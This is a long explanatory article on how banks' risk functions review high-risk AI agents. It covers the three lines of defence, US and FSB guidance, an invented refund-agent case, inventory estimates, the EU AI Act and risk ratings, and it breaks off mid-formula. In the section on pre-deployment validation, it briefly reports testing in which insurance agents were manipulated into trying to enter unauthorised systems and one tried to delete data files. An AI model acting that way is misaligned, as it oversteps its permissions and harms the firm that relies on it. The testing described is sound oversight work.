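# Second-line governance reviews of high-risk AI agents: scope, cadence and independence

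## AI agents, fleets and the three lines of defence

A second-line governance review is a periodic examination of an organisation's riskiest AI agents by its risk or compliance staff, who neither build nor run those agents. The name comes from the "three lines of defence", a scheme that separates the people who take a risk from the people who check it. Reviewers check whether each agent still has a valid approval, whether its controls work and whether its records match what it now does. Banks have documented their use of the scheme for the longest time, and much of the published practice comes from them and their supervisors.

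### Agents and fleets

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, data and accounts, with limited human direction. It runs on a base model, a general AI model that an outside developer usually supplies. Ordinary software gives the model a goal, instructions and a list of available tools, such as a database search, an email account or a payment system. The model returns a proposed step, the software carries it out and feeds back the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or a limit, an error or a person stops it.

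Suppose a customer disputes a card payment. A conventional fraud model returns a probability of fraud, say 0.83, and a member of staff or a fixed rule decides what to do. A chatbot might draft a reply, which somebody reads before sending. An agent with the right permissions can look up the transaction, check the merchant's history, settle the dispute in the customer's favour, pay the refund and send the letter. Someone can still catch a wrong score or a clumsy draft before it does any harm, but the money from a wrong refund may have left the bank before anyone notices the mistake.

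So a good deal of an agent's risk lies in what it can reach, which may have little to do with how clever it is. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, made this point in a framework for its examiners in November 2026. A crude rules-based agent that can start payments, the OCC (2026) observed, could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. (The OCC calls AI "super intelligence" in this framework, following a recent executive order. It means the technology that US law has so far called artificial intelligence, along with its promise and growing capabilities.)

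Agents also behave less predictably than scoring models. An agent can take different steps on different days in response to the same request, and its behaviour may shift when the developer updates the base model, even if the bank has changed nothing. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists both variable output and reliance on continuously updated outside models among the reasons a bank might adapt its usual methods of checking.

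A fleet is all the AI agents an organisation runs, including those it bought and those staff built for themselves. Once an organisation has access to a base model, adding an agent to the fleet may take little more than new instructions and a few permissions, so departments make their own. Suppliers also add agents to software the organisation already uses. Having many specialised agents can also improve security, since an agent that handles only card disputes needs far less access than one that does everything in the back office. The OCC says banks already use agents for credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service, and it expects examiners to encounter uses that nobody anticipated when it wrote the framework.

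An organisation with a fleet of agents can lose track of what it runs. Agents that share a base model, tool, credential or supplier can also fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The basic way to keep track of agents is an inventory that lists each one with its owner, purpose, permissions and risk tier. Agents placed in the top tier, either by law or by the organisation's own rating, are high-risk agents, and second-line reviewers spend most of their time on them.

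### What each line does

The first line is the teams that build, own and operate an agent and are responsible for its risk. The second line is the risk and compliance functions, which set standards and challenge the first line but do not operate agents. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

Suppose the card department wants to raise its dispute agent's refund limit from $200 to $2,000. The department and its engineers, as the first line, justify the change, run the tests and are accountable for the losses if the agent pays false claims. The risk function asks whether the tests included customers who lie, and it may refuse the change or attach conditions. A year later, an internal auditor selects this decision for review and checks whether the risk function examined the tests before signing off.

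Banks were using three lines of defence before the standard text appeared. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors from many countries agree common standards, set out the arrangement in its 2011 principles for managing operational risk, meaning the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems or from outside events. The committee described three lines as common industry practice: business-line management, an independent operational-risk function and an independent review.

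The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, published the best-known version of the three lines of defence in a January 2013 position paper. It divided an organisation's functions into those that own and manage risks, those that oversee risks and those that provide independent assurance. It recommended the model to organisations of any size, including those outside banking.

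In 2020 the institute revised the model and dropped "of defence" from the name, because it wanted risk management to help an organisation reach its goals as well as protect it. The revision treats the lines as roles that an organisation can combine or separate as it sees fit, whereas many readers of the 2013 paper had understood them as three separate units. First-line and second-line roles both belong to management, and only internal audit must be fully independent of it. A risk officer who reviews an agent can therefore be independent of the team that runs it while answering to the same chief executive. The Basel Committee kept the three lines when it revised its own principles in 2021.

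### Criticisms of the scheme

The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which Parliament set up after traders rigged the Libor interest rate, was one of the harshest critics of the three lines. In its 2013 report, *Changing Banking for Good*, the commission concluded that they had given banks a misplaced sense of security. It found that responsibilities had blurred, accountability had weakened, and staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the standing to challenge revenue-earning staff.

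Blurred duties between the lines of defence are easy to recognise in any organisation that runs AI agents. The few people who understand the technology tend to work with the builders, so the risk function borrows them. Or a risk specialist helps design an agent's controls and reviews those same controls six months later. The general problem is older than AI agents. In 2014 the Basel Committee reviewed how large banks applied its principles and found that the assignment of roles among the lines still needed work.

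Defenders reply that this is a failure of execution, which an organisation can fix by writing down who decides what. The institute partly took this approach in its 2020 revision, which asks organisations to assign roles deliberately and coordinate them. But the revision also makes it easier to blend roles, and a critic could fairly say that the institute responded to the blurring by permitting it.

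A more serious complaint is that having three lines can give false comfort. Each line may relax because the others are watching, and all three may base their approval on the same evidence. In a 2015 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, a training and research body for bank supervisors, Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto identified weaknesses in every line: first-line staff with incentives to take risks, second-line functions that lacked enough independence and skills, and internal auditors whose risk assessments were subjective. They proposed a fourth line made up of external auditors and supervisors.

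More recently, some in the industry have seen US policy move the other way. Xiao (2026), in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, reported risk managers' warning that auditors were replacing supervisors, which could compromise the auditors' independence. If the risk managers are right, the third line is taking on more work while outside supervision of it weakens.

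Defenders usually answer this complaint by asking what would replace the three lines. With a single line, the team that gains from an agent would also be the only judge of its safety. That seems a good reason to keep some separation, but it does not show that the separation works in any given organisation. Evidence is scarce because companies with three well-run lines differ from other companies in so many ways that comparing them shows little. If the risk function reviews an agent by reading only the builders' reports, its approval adds almost no assurance, and an audit of that approval adds even less.

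### Artefacts and reviews

Much of what the second line reads consists of governance artefacts, the records that govern an agent or show how people govern it, such as risk assessments, approvals, permission lists and incident logs. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's framework describes another example, the statement of purpose. Before deployment, and again after a material change, a bank may write down what an agent is for and what it is not for, who or what may call on it, which data and systems it may use, which actions it may take, and when a person has to step in or suspend it. For the dispute agent, a one-page statement could allow refunds up to $200 on card payments, bar access to savings accounts, and require a human decision on any second claim from the same customer within a month.

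A governance review is the second line's periodic check of whether an agent is still properly approved, controlled and documented. For example, a reviewer might compare the documentation for a bank's dispute agent with the agent's access rights in the bank's systems, and discover that it can open savings accounts. An engineer granted that access for a test in February and forgot to withdraw it. The reviewer would record a finding, which is a defect with a severity, an owner and a deadline.

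If the agent never used the extra access, its daily figures would have looked normal. Those figures are part of operational monitoring, the first line's continuous tracking of what an agent does and how well it performs. The bank could also have caught the problem in February if it had treated every new permission as a trigger, an event that calls for a review before the next scheduled one.

### The gap in US guidance

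Until April 2026, the obvious text for American banks to consult when checking an automated system was the guidance on "model risk", the risk of loss from relying on quantitative models. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued it in 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, or SR 26-2. The OCC issued the same guidance to national banks as *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13.

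The agencies now define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. In footnote 3, they also exclude generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Most importantly for agents, they add in the same footnote that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool outside the guidance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), interprets this to mean that agents are still subject to the general expectations for a bank's risk management.

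The boundary produces some odd results. If the dispute agent consults a conventional fraud model, the guidance covers the score but not the agent that pays out based on it. The OCC's own example of a risky system, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, appears to be excluded both as an agent and as rule-based software.

Even for the models it covers, the new guidance is looser than the old. The agencies state that it sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices and breaches of law. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that it drops the requirement to review each model at least once a year and most of the detail on reviewers' independence. It keeps a short account of "effective challenge", which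 means critical analysis by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get things changed. A bank that chose to apply the guidance to its agents anyway would find sensible principles but no schedule for reviews.

The American Banker column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that the agencies had left bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. Excluding agentic AI from the guidance removed a shared standard before another was ready. The exclusion does have some merit, since a definition built around numerical estimates poorly suits an agent that pays refunds, and rules written in early 2026 might have become outdated quickly.

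In April the OCC announced that the agencies planned to issue, "in the near future", a request for information about model risk in general and about how banks use AI, including AI agents. Such a request gathers comments but doesn't create rules. There is no sign that the agencies had published it by early December 2026, more than seven months later.

The OCC then filled part of the gap alone with an examiner framework, released on 4 November 2026 with the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, because the April principles cover the rest. Its sixteen components include permitted use, risk classification, human oversight, testing, and internal audit and independent challenge. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, so a bank can review agents through the risk functions it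 already has.

The framework loosely binds examiners' work and does not bind banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks will probably still read it closely because, as Morrison Foerster notes, it offers some insight into what examiners may consider.

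State regulators have taken a similar approach. Pape (2026) reported in September, in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

Examiners had started asking banks about AI well before these documents appeared. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed reports that, by June, regulators were raising AI in routine bank examinations. Sources in The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* said regulators were trying to understand how banks used the technology and were not yet prescribing anything. By October the questions had become more pointed, and US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to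 *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). A bank's second line has to help answer that question, and for now it must largely write the standard for doing so itself.

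## How a governance review differs from operational monitoring

Staff who monitor an agent's operation take its limits as given and check whether it stays within them, while governance reviewers ask whether those limits are still right, whether the proper person approved them, and whether the monitoring would catch a breach. People easily confuse the two activities because they often draw on the same logs.

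Operators compare an agent's behaviour with the limit that engineers have set in its software. Reviewers compare that limit with the approved one, and then ask whether the approved one still makes sense. Suppose a bank approved an agent for refunds of up to $200, but its software allows $500 and its largest refund so far is $480. A reviewer would notice that the agent has gone well beyond its approval, which an operator checking refunds against the $500 limit would miss.

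| | Operational monitoring | Governance review |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Is the agent working properly and within its limits? | Are the limits, approvals and monitoring still right? |
| Object | The agent's actions and their results | The agent's current use and permissions, its approval, and the first line's controls over it |
| Evidence | Live logs, alerts, error rates, complaints, samples of recent cases | Approvals, risk assessments, change records and incident logs, checked against the live system |
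| Timing | Continuous | At set intervals, and early after a trigger |
| Who acts | The team that owns or runs the agent | Risk or compliance staff who do not run it |
| What they may order | Block an action, pause the agent, undo a change, pass a case to a person | Fix a defect by a deadline, tighten a limit, improve the monitoring, reapply for approval, stop using the agent |

The reviewers' powers depend on the organisation's policy. One risk function may be able to withdraw an approval, while another can only take its objection to a senior committee.

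Governance reviews and operational monitoring cannot replace each other. If an update to the base model makes an agent pay the same claim twice, an operator with a decent alert can pause the agent within minutes, whereas a quarterly reviewer might not arrive for almost three months. But an operator who looks at the agent every day has little reason to ask whether it should have this job at all. Slow changes are also harder to notice for someone who has watched every small step.

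### A refund agent with green dashboards

The bank, agent and figures in this example are invented. In June, the bank's risk function approves the card-dispute agent described earlier, which staff call the refund agent, for use with personal cardholders. The agent may issue up to 400 refunds a day of up to $200 each, and only as credits to the customer's card. If it reached both limits and every refund was wrong, it would pay out 400 times $200, or $80,000, in a day, which the risk function considers acceptable.

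Over the next quarter, three people change the agent's setup. On 14 July, after an airline collapses and claims pile up, an operations manager raises the limit to $500. On 6 August, an engineer gives the agent a tool for making bank transfers, because some customers have closed their cards and can't receive a credit. On 1 September, a product manager starts sending it disputes from small businesses and raises the daily cap to 600. Each has the system permissions and a decent reason to make the change, but none tells the risk function.

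| | Approved in June | In force on 30 September |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single refund | $200 | $500 |
| Refunds per day | Up to 400 | Up to 600 |
| Method of payment | Credit to card | Credit to card or bank transfer |
| Customers | Personal | Personal and small-business |
| Most the agent could pay out in a day | $80,000 | $300,000 |

The dashboards stay green all quarter, and nobody has tampered with them. The alert for refunds over the limit reads that limit from the same settings file as the agent, so when the manager raised the agent's limit, the alert's threshold rose too.

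The team also checks a random sample of 100 decisions each week and tolerates an error rate of 3%. The agent's error rate for personal cardholders is 1.5%. Suppose it gets 10% of small-business disputes wrong because the bank never tested it on them. If those disputes make up 5% of its cases, the overall error rate rises only to about 1.9%, which is still within the limit, so the indicator doesn't change colour.

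The first line sees all of this as it happens, but each person sees only part of it. The operations manager knows about the limit, the engineer about the tool and the product manager about the customers, so nobody has multiplied 600 by $500 to get $300,000.

The second line sees nothing until its scheduled review in early October, twelve weeks after the first change. A reviewer then compares the June approval with the live settings and finds the differences in an afternoon. The bank transfers worry her most, because the bank may struggle to get that money back. She records the findings and requires the card department either to return to the June terms or to apply for a new approval. She also requires the engineers to make the dashboard take its limit from the approval record. The department may well get its $500 limit, which might have been sensible all along, but she objects that the bank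 took on almost four times the exposure without anyone deciding to.

Internal audit selects the agent the following spring. The auditor is as interested in the risk function as in the card department, and asks why the reviewers learned only in October about a change made in July and how many other agents changed in the same way.

A script that compared the settings with the approval every night would have caught the new limit by 15 July, and the bank should write one. But this kind of monitoring would not have shown whether $200 was the right limit in the first place, or whether the airline's collapse had changed who was making claims. It would also work only if somebody had recorded the approval in a form that a script can read.

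Practitioners describe the same kind of drift in real firms. *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure*, a sponsored article on Risk.net, reports on a roundtable held with the technology company Cisco in June 2026. Participants said a tool may start as a research aid, become a regular part of the work, and end up shaping operational decisions. Some doubted that the second and third lines could see what was happening inside individual departments.

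### How the Financial Stability Board divides the work

The fullest official account of what each line should do about AI is Sound Practice 2 in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation report of 10 June 2026. It was published by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities and international standard-setters. The FSB suggests that first-line staff assess the business results, controls, importance and risks of each use of AI, while second-line staff keep an overview of AI risks across the organisation. Second-line staff may also make their own assessments of compliance, data quality, explainability, performance and conduct risk (broadly, harm to customers or markets from a firm's behaviour). Internal auditors provide independent assurance in proportion to the stakes.

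Both lines assess risk and may look at performance, but the second line adds independence and breadth. A reviewer who covers all the organization's agents might notice that five other agents gained a bank-transfer tool in the same month as the refund agent, which no single department would know.

The FSB offers its practices as a voluntary menu and says that firms may build on the three lines or create other structures. It mostly describes what each line "may" do. But it says that keeping those who audit, evaluate and test separate from the developers is "essential".

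Sound Practice 2 does not assign a quarterly review of agents to anyone. The FSB places ongoing monitoring under performance management. Under organisational adaptability, it lists periodic review of governance, controls and oversight roles as something firms can do, but does not name who should do it. Giving that review to the second line fits the roles the FSB describes, but is the organisation's choice.

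In the consultation report, the FSB found that some banks list in their inventories the tools each agent can use and the guardrails around it. The more mature ones "certify" an agent for defined uses and record the permitted scope. A reviewer can compare that record with the live system, which would have made the refund agent's review much quicker.

The FSB published its final report on 15 October. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), it contains twelve voluntary practices, the second of which still covers governance and accountability. The revisions added material on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes stronger recommendations on human oversight in higher-risk uses, including that firms set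 clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. Neither article mentions a change to the division of work between the lines of defence, although a short news report could easily omit one.

Both lines have a role in these approval triggers. For the refund agent, a first-line employee would decide each claim the agent escalates, such as a customer's second claim within a month. A second-line reviewer would ask whether a month is the right period and whether the employee ever rejects an escalated claim.

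The FSB also dropped a guideline that firms should treat AI as "synthetic employees". In the replacement, quoted by The Express Tribune, the FSB warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The refund agent's case suggests one practical reason to be cautious about comparing agents to employees. If a refund limit more than doubled overnight, a bank couldn't count on an agent to ask whether the boss knew, as a new clerk might.

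Practitioners describe the second line's job in more detail than the FSB does. In *Is the Three Lines Model Still Valid in the Agentic Era?* (2026), Antonella Serine, who co-founded KLA Digital and once worked at the bank BNP Paribas, argues that second-line staff should turn principles into thresholds, triggers and requirements for evidence. For example, they should decide how much an agent's behaviour may drift before somebody reviews it, and what separates a material change from ordinary maintenance. She says the first line should set out which decisions the system may take and where a person must step in.

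If a bank had adopted Serine's division, somebody would have had to decide in advance whether raising a limit from $200 to $500 was maintenance, a question the three people in the example never faced. Reviewers also need records that go back far enough. Serine notes that the European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs from systems it classes as high-risk to be kept for at least six months. That is long enough for a quarterly review, but a bank that deleted its logs after six months and reviewed its agents once a year would be missing half the year's logs.

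### Hard cases

Real organisations do not always fit the table neatly, and the FSB does not settle every case. A reasonable test is whether the reviewer would be judging something they built, decided or run.

A central AI office often fails this test. The FSB describes a very large bank that found the limits of letting each department develop its own AI and set up a central group reporting to the chief executive. The group chooses which uses to pursue first, coordinates their deployment, and ensures that departments apply risk, security and compliance standards consistently. The FSB presents this as a success, and it may well be, since a single office can stop departments from each inventing their own rules.

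But if such an office also runs the platform that gives agents their logins, tools and access to a base model, it is a first-line team for that platform, whatever its title. It can write the technical standards and do useful checks that departments follow them, but it can't independently review the platform or how well its own standards work. If the refund agent gained its transfer tool through the office's platform, someone outside the office needs to ask why the platform allowed it.

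Risk staff who help design controls may later have to review their own work. Still, the FSB wants risk managers, developers and business owners to share knowledge, and a risk function that refused to talk to engineers until an agent was finished would find defects late, when they cost more to fix. Risk staff can set a requirement and still review the result independently, but designing the solution gives them a stake in it. For example, a risk specialist who tells the card department that it must stop duplicate refunds can later check whether it has. If she also writes the rule that detects duplicates, a colleague should review that rule. A firm with only one risk specialist may have to borrow or hire a reviewer.

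A second line can have live access to dashboards and remain a second line, provided it only observes. With access, a risk officer who sees complaints climbing in August can ask about them then instead of waiting until October. Problems start when the operators rely on the second line to do their monitoring. If the card department stops watching its evening alerts because the risk function also has the dashboard, the risk function has become part of operations, and nobody is checking whether the monitoring works. The power to order a pause in an emergency seems compatible with the second line's role, but clearing the alerts every night does not. A shared dashboard also doesn't give the reviewer independent evidence, since the refund agent's over-limit alert would have been green on the risk officer's screen too.

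Validation before deployment shares features with both governance review and operational monitoring. Validators test how the agent behaves, as operators do, but before launch and ideally independently of the builders. According to DIGIT's account of a case in the FSB's final report, a large life insurer found during testing that agents could be manipulated into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. Such findings help the second line decide whether to approve an agent and on what terms.

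In a later governance review, the reviewer starts from that decision and checks whether the tests still apply. The bank in the example had tested its agent on personal cardholders and refunds of up to $200, so by September it had no test results for a growing part of the agent's work. The reviewer could ask for new tests without running them herself.

Internal auditors sometimes examine the same evidence as everybody else. Serine recommends that they trace real cases from the information that came in to the action that followed, instead of reading committee minutes. This is still an audit because the results go to the board. If auditors carry out the quarterly reviews because the risk function is short of staff, they can no longer give the board an independent opinion of those reviews.

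### The case for moving governance to the first line

Some in the industry argue that agents shift governance towards the people who build them. Many of them have something to sell, so their argument needs scrutiny, though it may still be right. In *First-Line Governance* (2026), Arthur, a company that sells software for governing agents, argues that older software was predictable enough for compliance staff to review after it was built. Arthur says an agent's risks appear while it runs, when it invents an answer or accesses a system it shouldn't, so the controls must run alongside it.

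Arthur uses "controls" to mean checks on what goes into the model and on the actions that come out, automatic tests on live traffic, access only to the tools an agent needs, and a named owner. Builders are best placed to install these. Arthur also says, without giving figures, that interest in governance is growing fastest among builders, who increasingly refuse to release an agent without such controls.

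Deloitte, which sells assurance services, writes in *The Role of Assurance in an Agentic Ecosystem* that periodic snapshots are no longer enough when agents make thousands of decisions a day. It says documents go out of date, a test on one day gives limited confidence, and interviews with staff count for less as evidence. It expects business and technology teams to design and run more of their own governance, with software collecting evidence continuously. Participants in the Risk.net roundtable likewise concluded that policy manuals and committee approvals are still necessary but can't control an agent at the moment it uses a tool.

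Quarterly governance reviews are surely too slow to stop individual bad refunds. At 400 refunds a day, the refund agent could make more than 36,000 between reviews, so the first line must run the controls that do this.

The second line doesn't necessarily have less to do when the builders own more of the controls, because the organisation then depends more on people who benefit from the agent to set its limits, choose its tests and decide what turns a dashboard red. In the example, almost everything the card department built worked as intended, but its controls all measured the agent against the department's own settings. Only someone who started from the approval was likely to notice this weakness.

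Arthur concedes much of this, warning that when each team governs its own agents, standards drift apart and the organisation ends up with "controls everywhere and visibility nowhere". It recommends a shared platform that lets the second and third lines see every agent, and it sells such a platform. Deloitte calls independent challenge "a critical safeguard" and argues that automation will change what assurance firms do without reducing demand for them, a conclusion that also suits its commercial interests. Still, the two agree that the second line matters, though a software vendor and an assurance firm might have been expected to disagree. Neither offers evidence from organisations that have tried working both with and without a second line.

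Second-line specialists can also lose sight of the whole agent. In its response to the FSB's consultation, the company Certavixx Technologies pointed out that responsibility for an agent may be split among those who handle model risk, operational risk, cyber security, data, conduct and suppliers. Each sees one component, and nobody answers for the authority delegated to the agent as a whole. Certavixx proposes that assurance cover the whole system. For the refund agent, one reviewer would look at the limit, the transfer tool and the new customers together. That seems to me the right description of the job, whatever an organisation calls it.

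A harder disagreement is over how far reviewers can rely on the first line's own tools. Deloitte expects reviewers to stop repeating technical tests that software has already run, and instead to check that the guardrails are in place, the monitoring covers the right risks, and the automatic records are complete and reliable. Deloitte has in mind organisations with tens of thousands of uses for agents, which could hardly review them any other way.

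A reviewer who followed this approach too literally might have passed the refund agent, because the card department's framework of alerts, weekly samples and an approval on file looked respectable on paper. The defect appeared only when someone compared the agent's settings with its approval. Reviewers therefore need to check the actual settings of at least some agents against their approvals, and to use some evidence that the first line's software did not produce. For the refund agent, the bank's payments ledger would show money leaving by bank transfer from August, regardless of what the dashboard showed.

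## Which agents the review covers and which risks they share

A governance review starts with the inventory, because reviewers can't assess an agent they don't know about. For a conventional model, such as a credit score, banks usually record its purpose, inputs, outputs, business line, risk tier and validation status. Those entries stay true until somebody at the bank changes the model. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) explain in *Recursive Governance* why entries for an agent go out of date more easily. A new instruction can change the agent's purpose, its inputs may include other agents' output, and the supplier can update the base model without any action by the bank.

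Some banks have responded by recording more about each agent. The inventories in the FSB's case study list each agent's components and identifier as well as its tools and guardrails. The FSB also suggests that firms document prohibited uses, known limitations and any dependence on other AI systems or suppliers. Some large banks keep their inventories in dedicated software that tracks approvals and maps the links between models. Others, which use less AI, keep theirs in a spreadsheet. None of this is compulsory, and the FSB expects the inventory fields to change as practice develops.

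Certification matters most for agents that a bank uses in several places. Some banks record such an agent's permitted uses and known risks under the agent itself, as well as under each process that uses it. Suppose a bank certifies an agent that reads receipts for staff expense claims, and the card department wants to use it for customer disputes. The department can reuse the tests of how accurately the agent reads receipts. But the bank still needs to assess the new use, because a stranger disputing a payment has less to lose by forging a receipt than an employee, who risks their job. A reviewer should check that the certificate covers what the agent now does.

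### Estimating how many agents are missing

An agent missing from the inventory will also be missing from every report staff build from it, and no error will appear. *Control 3.1 — Verification & Testing Playbook (Inventory Integrity)*, a practitioner's guide for financial firms that use Microsoft's cloud services, therefore treats a missing agent as seriously as a wrong entry. It tells staff to test for completeness first and to stop if they find a single omission. It also describes two easy ways to miss agents. One administration screen displays only 500 agents, so a larger fleet looks smaller than it is, and staff who check only the agents already in the inventory will always report a perfect match.

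The better comparison starts with agents found without using the inventory. Suppose a bank's inventory lists 180 agents. Its security team searches the access logs, which show which accounts used which systems, and finds 150 agents, of which 120 are in the inventory and 30 are not.

The two lists also allow a rough estimate of how many agents appear on neither. In the logs, 120 of 150 agents, or 80%, are registered. If the same share holds across the fleet, the 180 registered agents are 80% of the total:

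180 × 150 ÷ 120 = 225

The bank has about 225 agents, of which 45 are unregistered. It has found 30 of those in its logs, which leaves about 15 that nobody has seen. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by tagging one catch and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in the next.

Chance alone could move this estimate by about ten agents in either direction. A bigger problem is the assumption that an unregistered agent is as likely to appear in the logs as a registered one. The two lists often miss the same agents. For example, if an employee builds an agent on a personal subscription and pastes customer data into it by hand, the agent appears in neither the register nor the bank's access logs.

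The estimate is too low if the logs tend to miss the same agents as the register. The logs caught two-thirds of the registered agents (120 of 180), and the estimate assumes they also caught two-thirds of the unregistered ones, which can't be checked from the two lists alone. If they caught only one-third, the 30 unregistered agents in the logs would imply 90 unregistered agents and 270 agents in total.

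Poor matching instead raises the estimate. If ten agents are on both lists under different identifiers and nobody connects them, the overlap falls to 110 and the estimate rises to about 245. The bank should therefore clean up its identifiers first, then look for a third list that misses different agents, such as staff expense claims, which might reveal the personal subscriptions.

### Agents that are high-risk by law

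Once the bank knows which agents it has, it must decide which belong in the top tier. The law determines this for some agents. The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a product (such as a lift or a toy) covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one. It also classes a system as high-risk if its intended use falls within one of the eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including credit scoring of individuals), law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

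The obligations for these systems do not apply yet. Those for the Annex III areas were due in August 2026, but the EU has since amended the Act. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, which records final approval on 29 June 2026, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. The European Commission said the delay would help ensure that technical standards were ready first.

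An agent can be hard to place in these categories because it may have many uses. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, since much depends on the intended use. In draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission proposed treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses, such as hiring, in all the relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if those materials showed that such uses were feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

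An organisation that buys an agent can take on the provider's legal duties. Gardhouse and colleagues note that under the amended Act, a firm that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its provider. For example, a bank might buy a general office agent that its personnel department then uses to rank job applicants. The original provider must then help with documents, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out adapting the system for high-risk use. A reviewer should therefore check whether staff use a bought-in agent only as the contract allows.

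The legal test leaves out many agents that a bank would worry about. By September the refund agent could pay out $300,000 a day, but it is probably not high-risk under the Act, because settling a card dispute is not credit scoring. Lawmakers wrote the Act to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not a bank's own money, so the bank also needs its own rating.

### Internal ratings and the ARC method

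Internal ratings are mostly meant to measure how far an agent acts without a person, whether anyone can undo what it does, and how far the harm could spread. The FSB separates these risks from an agent's "materiality", meaning its importance to the firm's viability, critical operations and legal obligations. An agent that files routine documents may matter little to the business but still have access to a lot of sensitive data, so a bank that chose agents for review by their business importance would miss it.

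*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) sets out a method for rating agents that organisations build themselves. An assessor first records the agent's name, industry, region and type, such as coding assistant or transaction agent. The assessor then notes whether the agent pursues a goal, perceives its surroundings, acts on them, works in repeated cycles, adapts to feedback and has a defined stopping point. These six answers show how "agentic" the system is but do not affect its rating.

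Next, she chooses one of five autonomy levels, each named after the user's role. At level 1, the user is an operator who directs every action. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the work with the agent, and at level 3, a consultant who gives it advice when asked. At level 4, the user is an approver who decides only on specified risky actions, and at level 5, an observer who can only watch.

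The assessor then scores twelve dimensions from 1 to 3. The last column of this table shows how they apply to the invented refund agent under its June terms.

| Dimension | Scores 1 | Scores 3 | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | No real-time oversight | 2 |
| Decision scope | One specific task | Enterprise-wide decisions | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 1 |
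| Action authority | Reads or advises only | Executes transactions | 3 |
| System reach | One internal system | Cross-domain or third-party systems | 2 |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | Enterprise-wide or public-facing | 3 |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 1 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 2 |
| Control authority | Stands alone | Directs a fleet of agents | 1 |
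| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive | Regulated or most valuable | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | Combines no data | Combines data across sessions or draws inferences | 2 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several tools or external routes | 2 |

An agent is high-risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or has autonomy level 5. It is low-risk if it scores 1 on every dimension, and medium-risk otherwise. The refund agent meets three of the high-risk criteria. For high-risk agents, Liu and colleagues recommend controls such as outside validation and continuous monitoring, and say some may need board approval.

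The method also uses the average score, with a threshold of 1.5 between low and medium risk, but the average never changes the result. It can reach 1.5 only if at least one dimension scores 2 or 3. Autonomy level aside, the highest single score always decides the tier.

Liu and colleagues believe that no number of harmless features should offset one dangerous feature in an agent's rating, though they concede that critics may find this too restrictive. In their illustration, four of the seven types of agent are high-risk and none is low-risk. A rating that puts most agents in the top tier does little to help reviewers decide where to spend their time, although they can still rank agents within the tier by their individual scores.

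The individual scores also show changes that don't affect the tier. When the engineer gave the refund agent a tool for bank transfers, its reversibility score should have risen from 2 to 3. The agent was already in the top tier, so a reviewer who compared only the tiers would have missed the change that worried the bank most.

Assessors can also disagree about the scores, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They describe transaction agents as executing payments and purchases, yet their worked example scores such an agent 1 for action authority, which the rubric reserves for agents that only read or advise. The agent is rated medium-risk as a result, but would be high-risk with the 3 that the rubric seems to require. The second line should therefore score some agents itself before it sees the first line's answers.

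Narayanan and Nagaraj use a weighted sum instead:

risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

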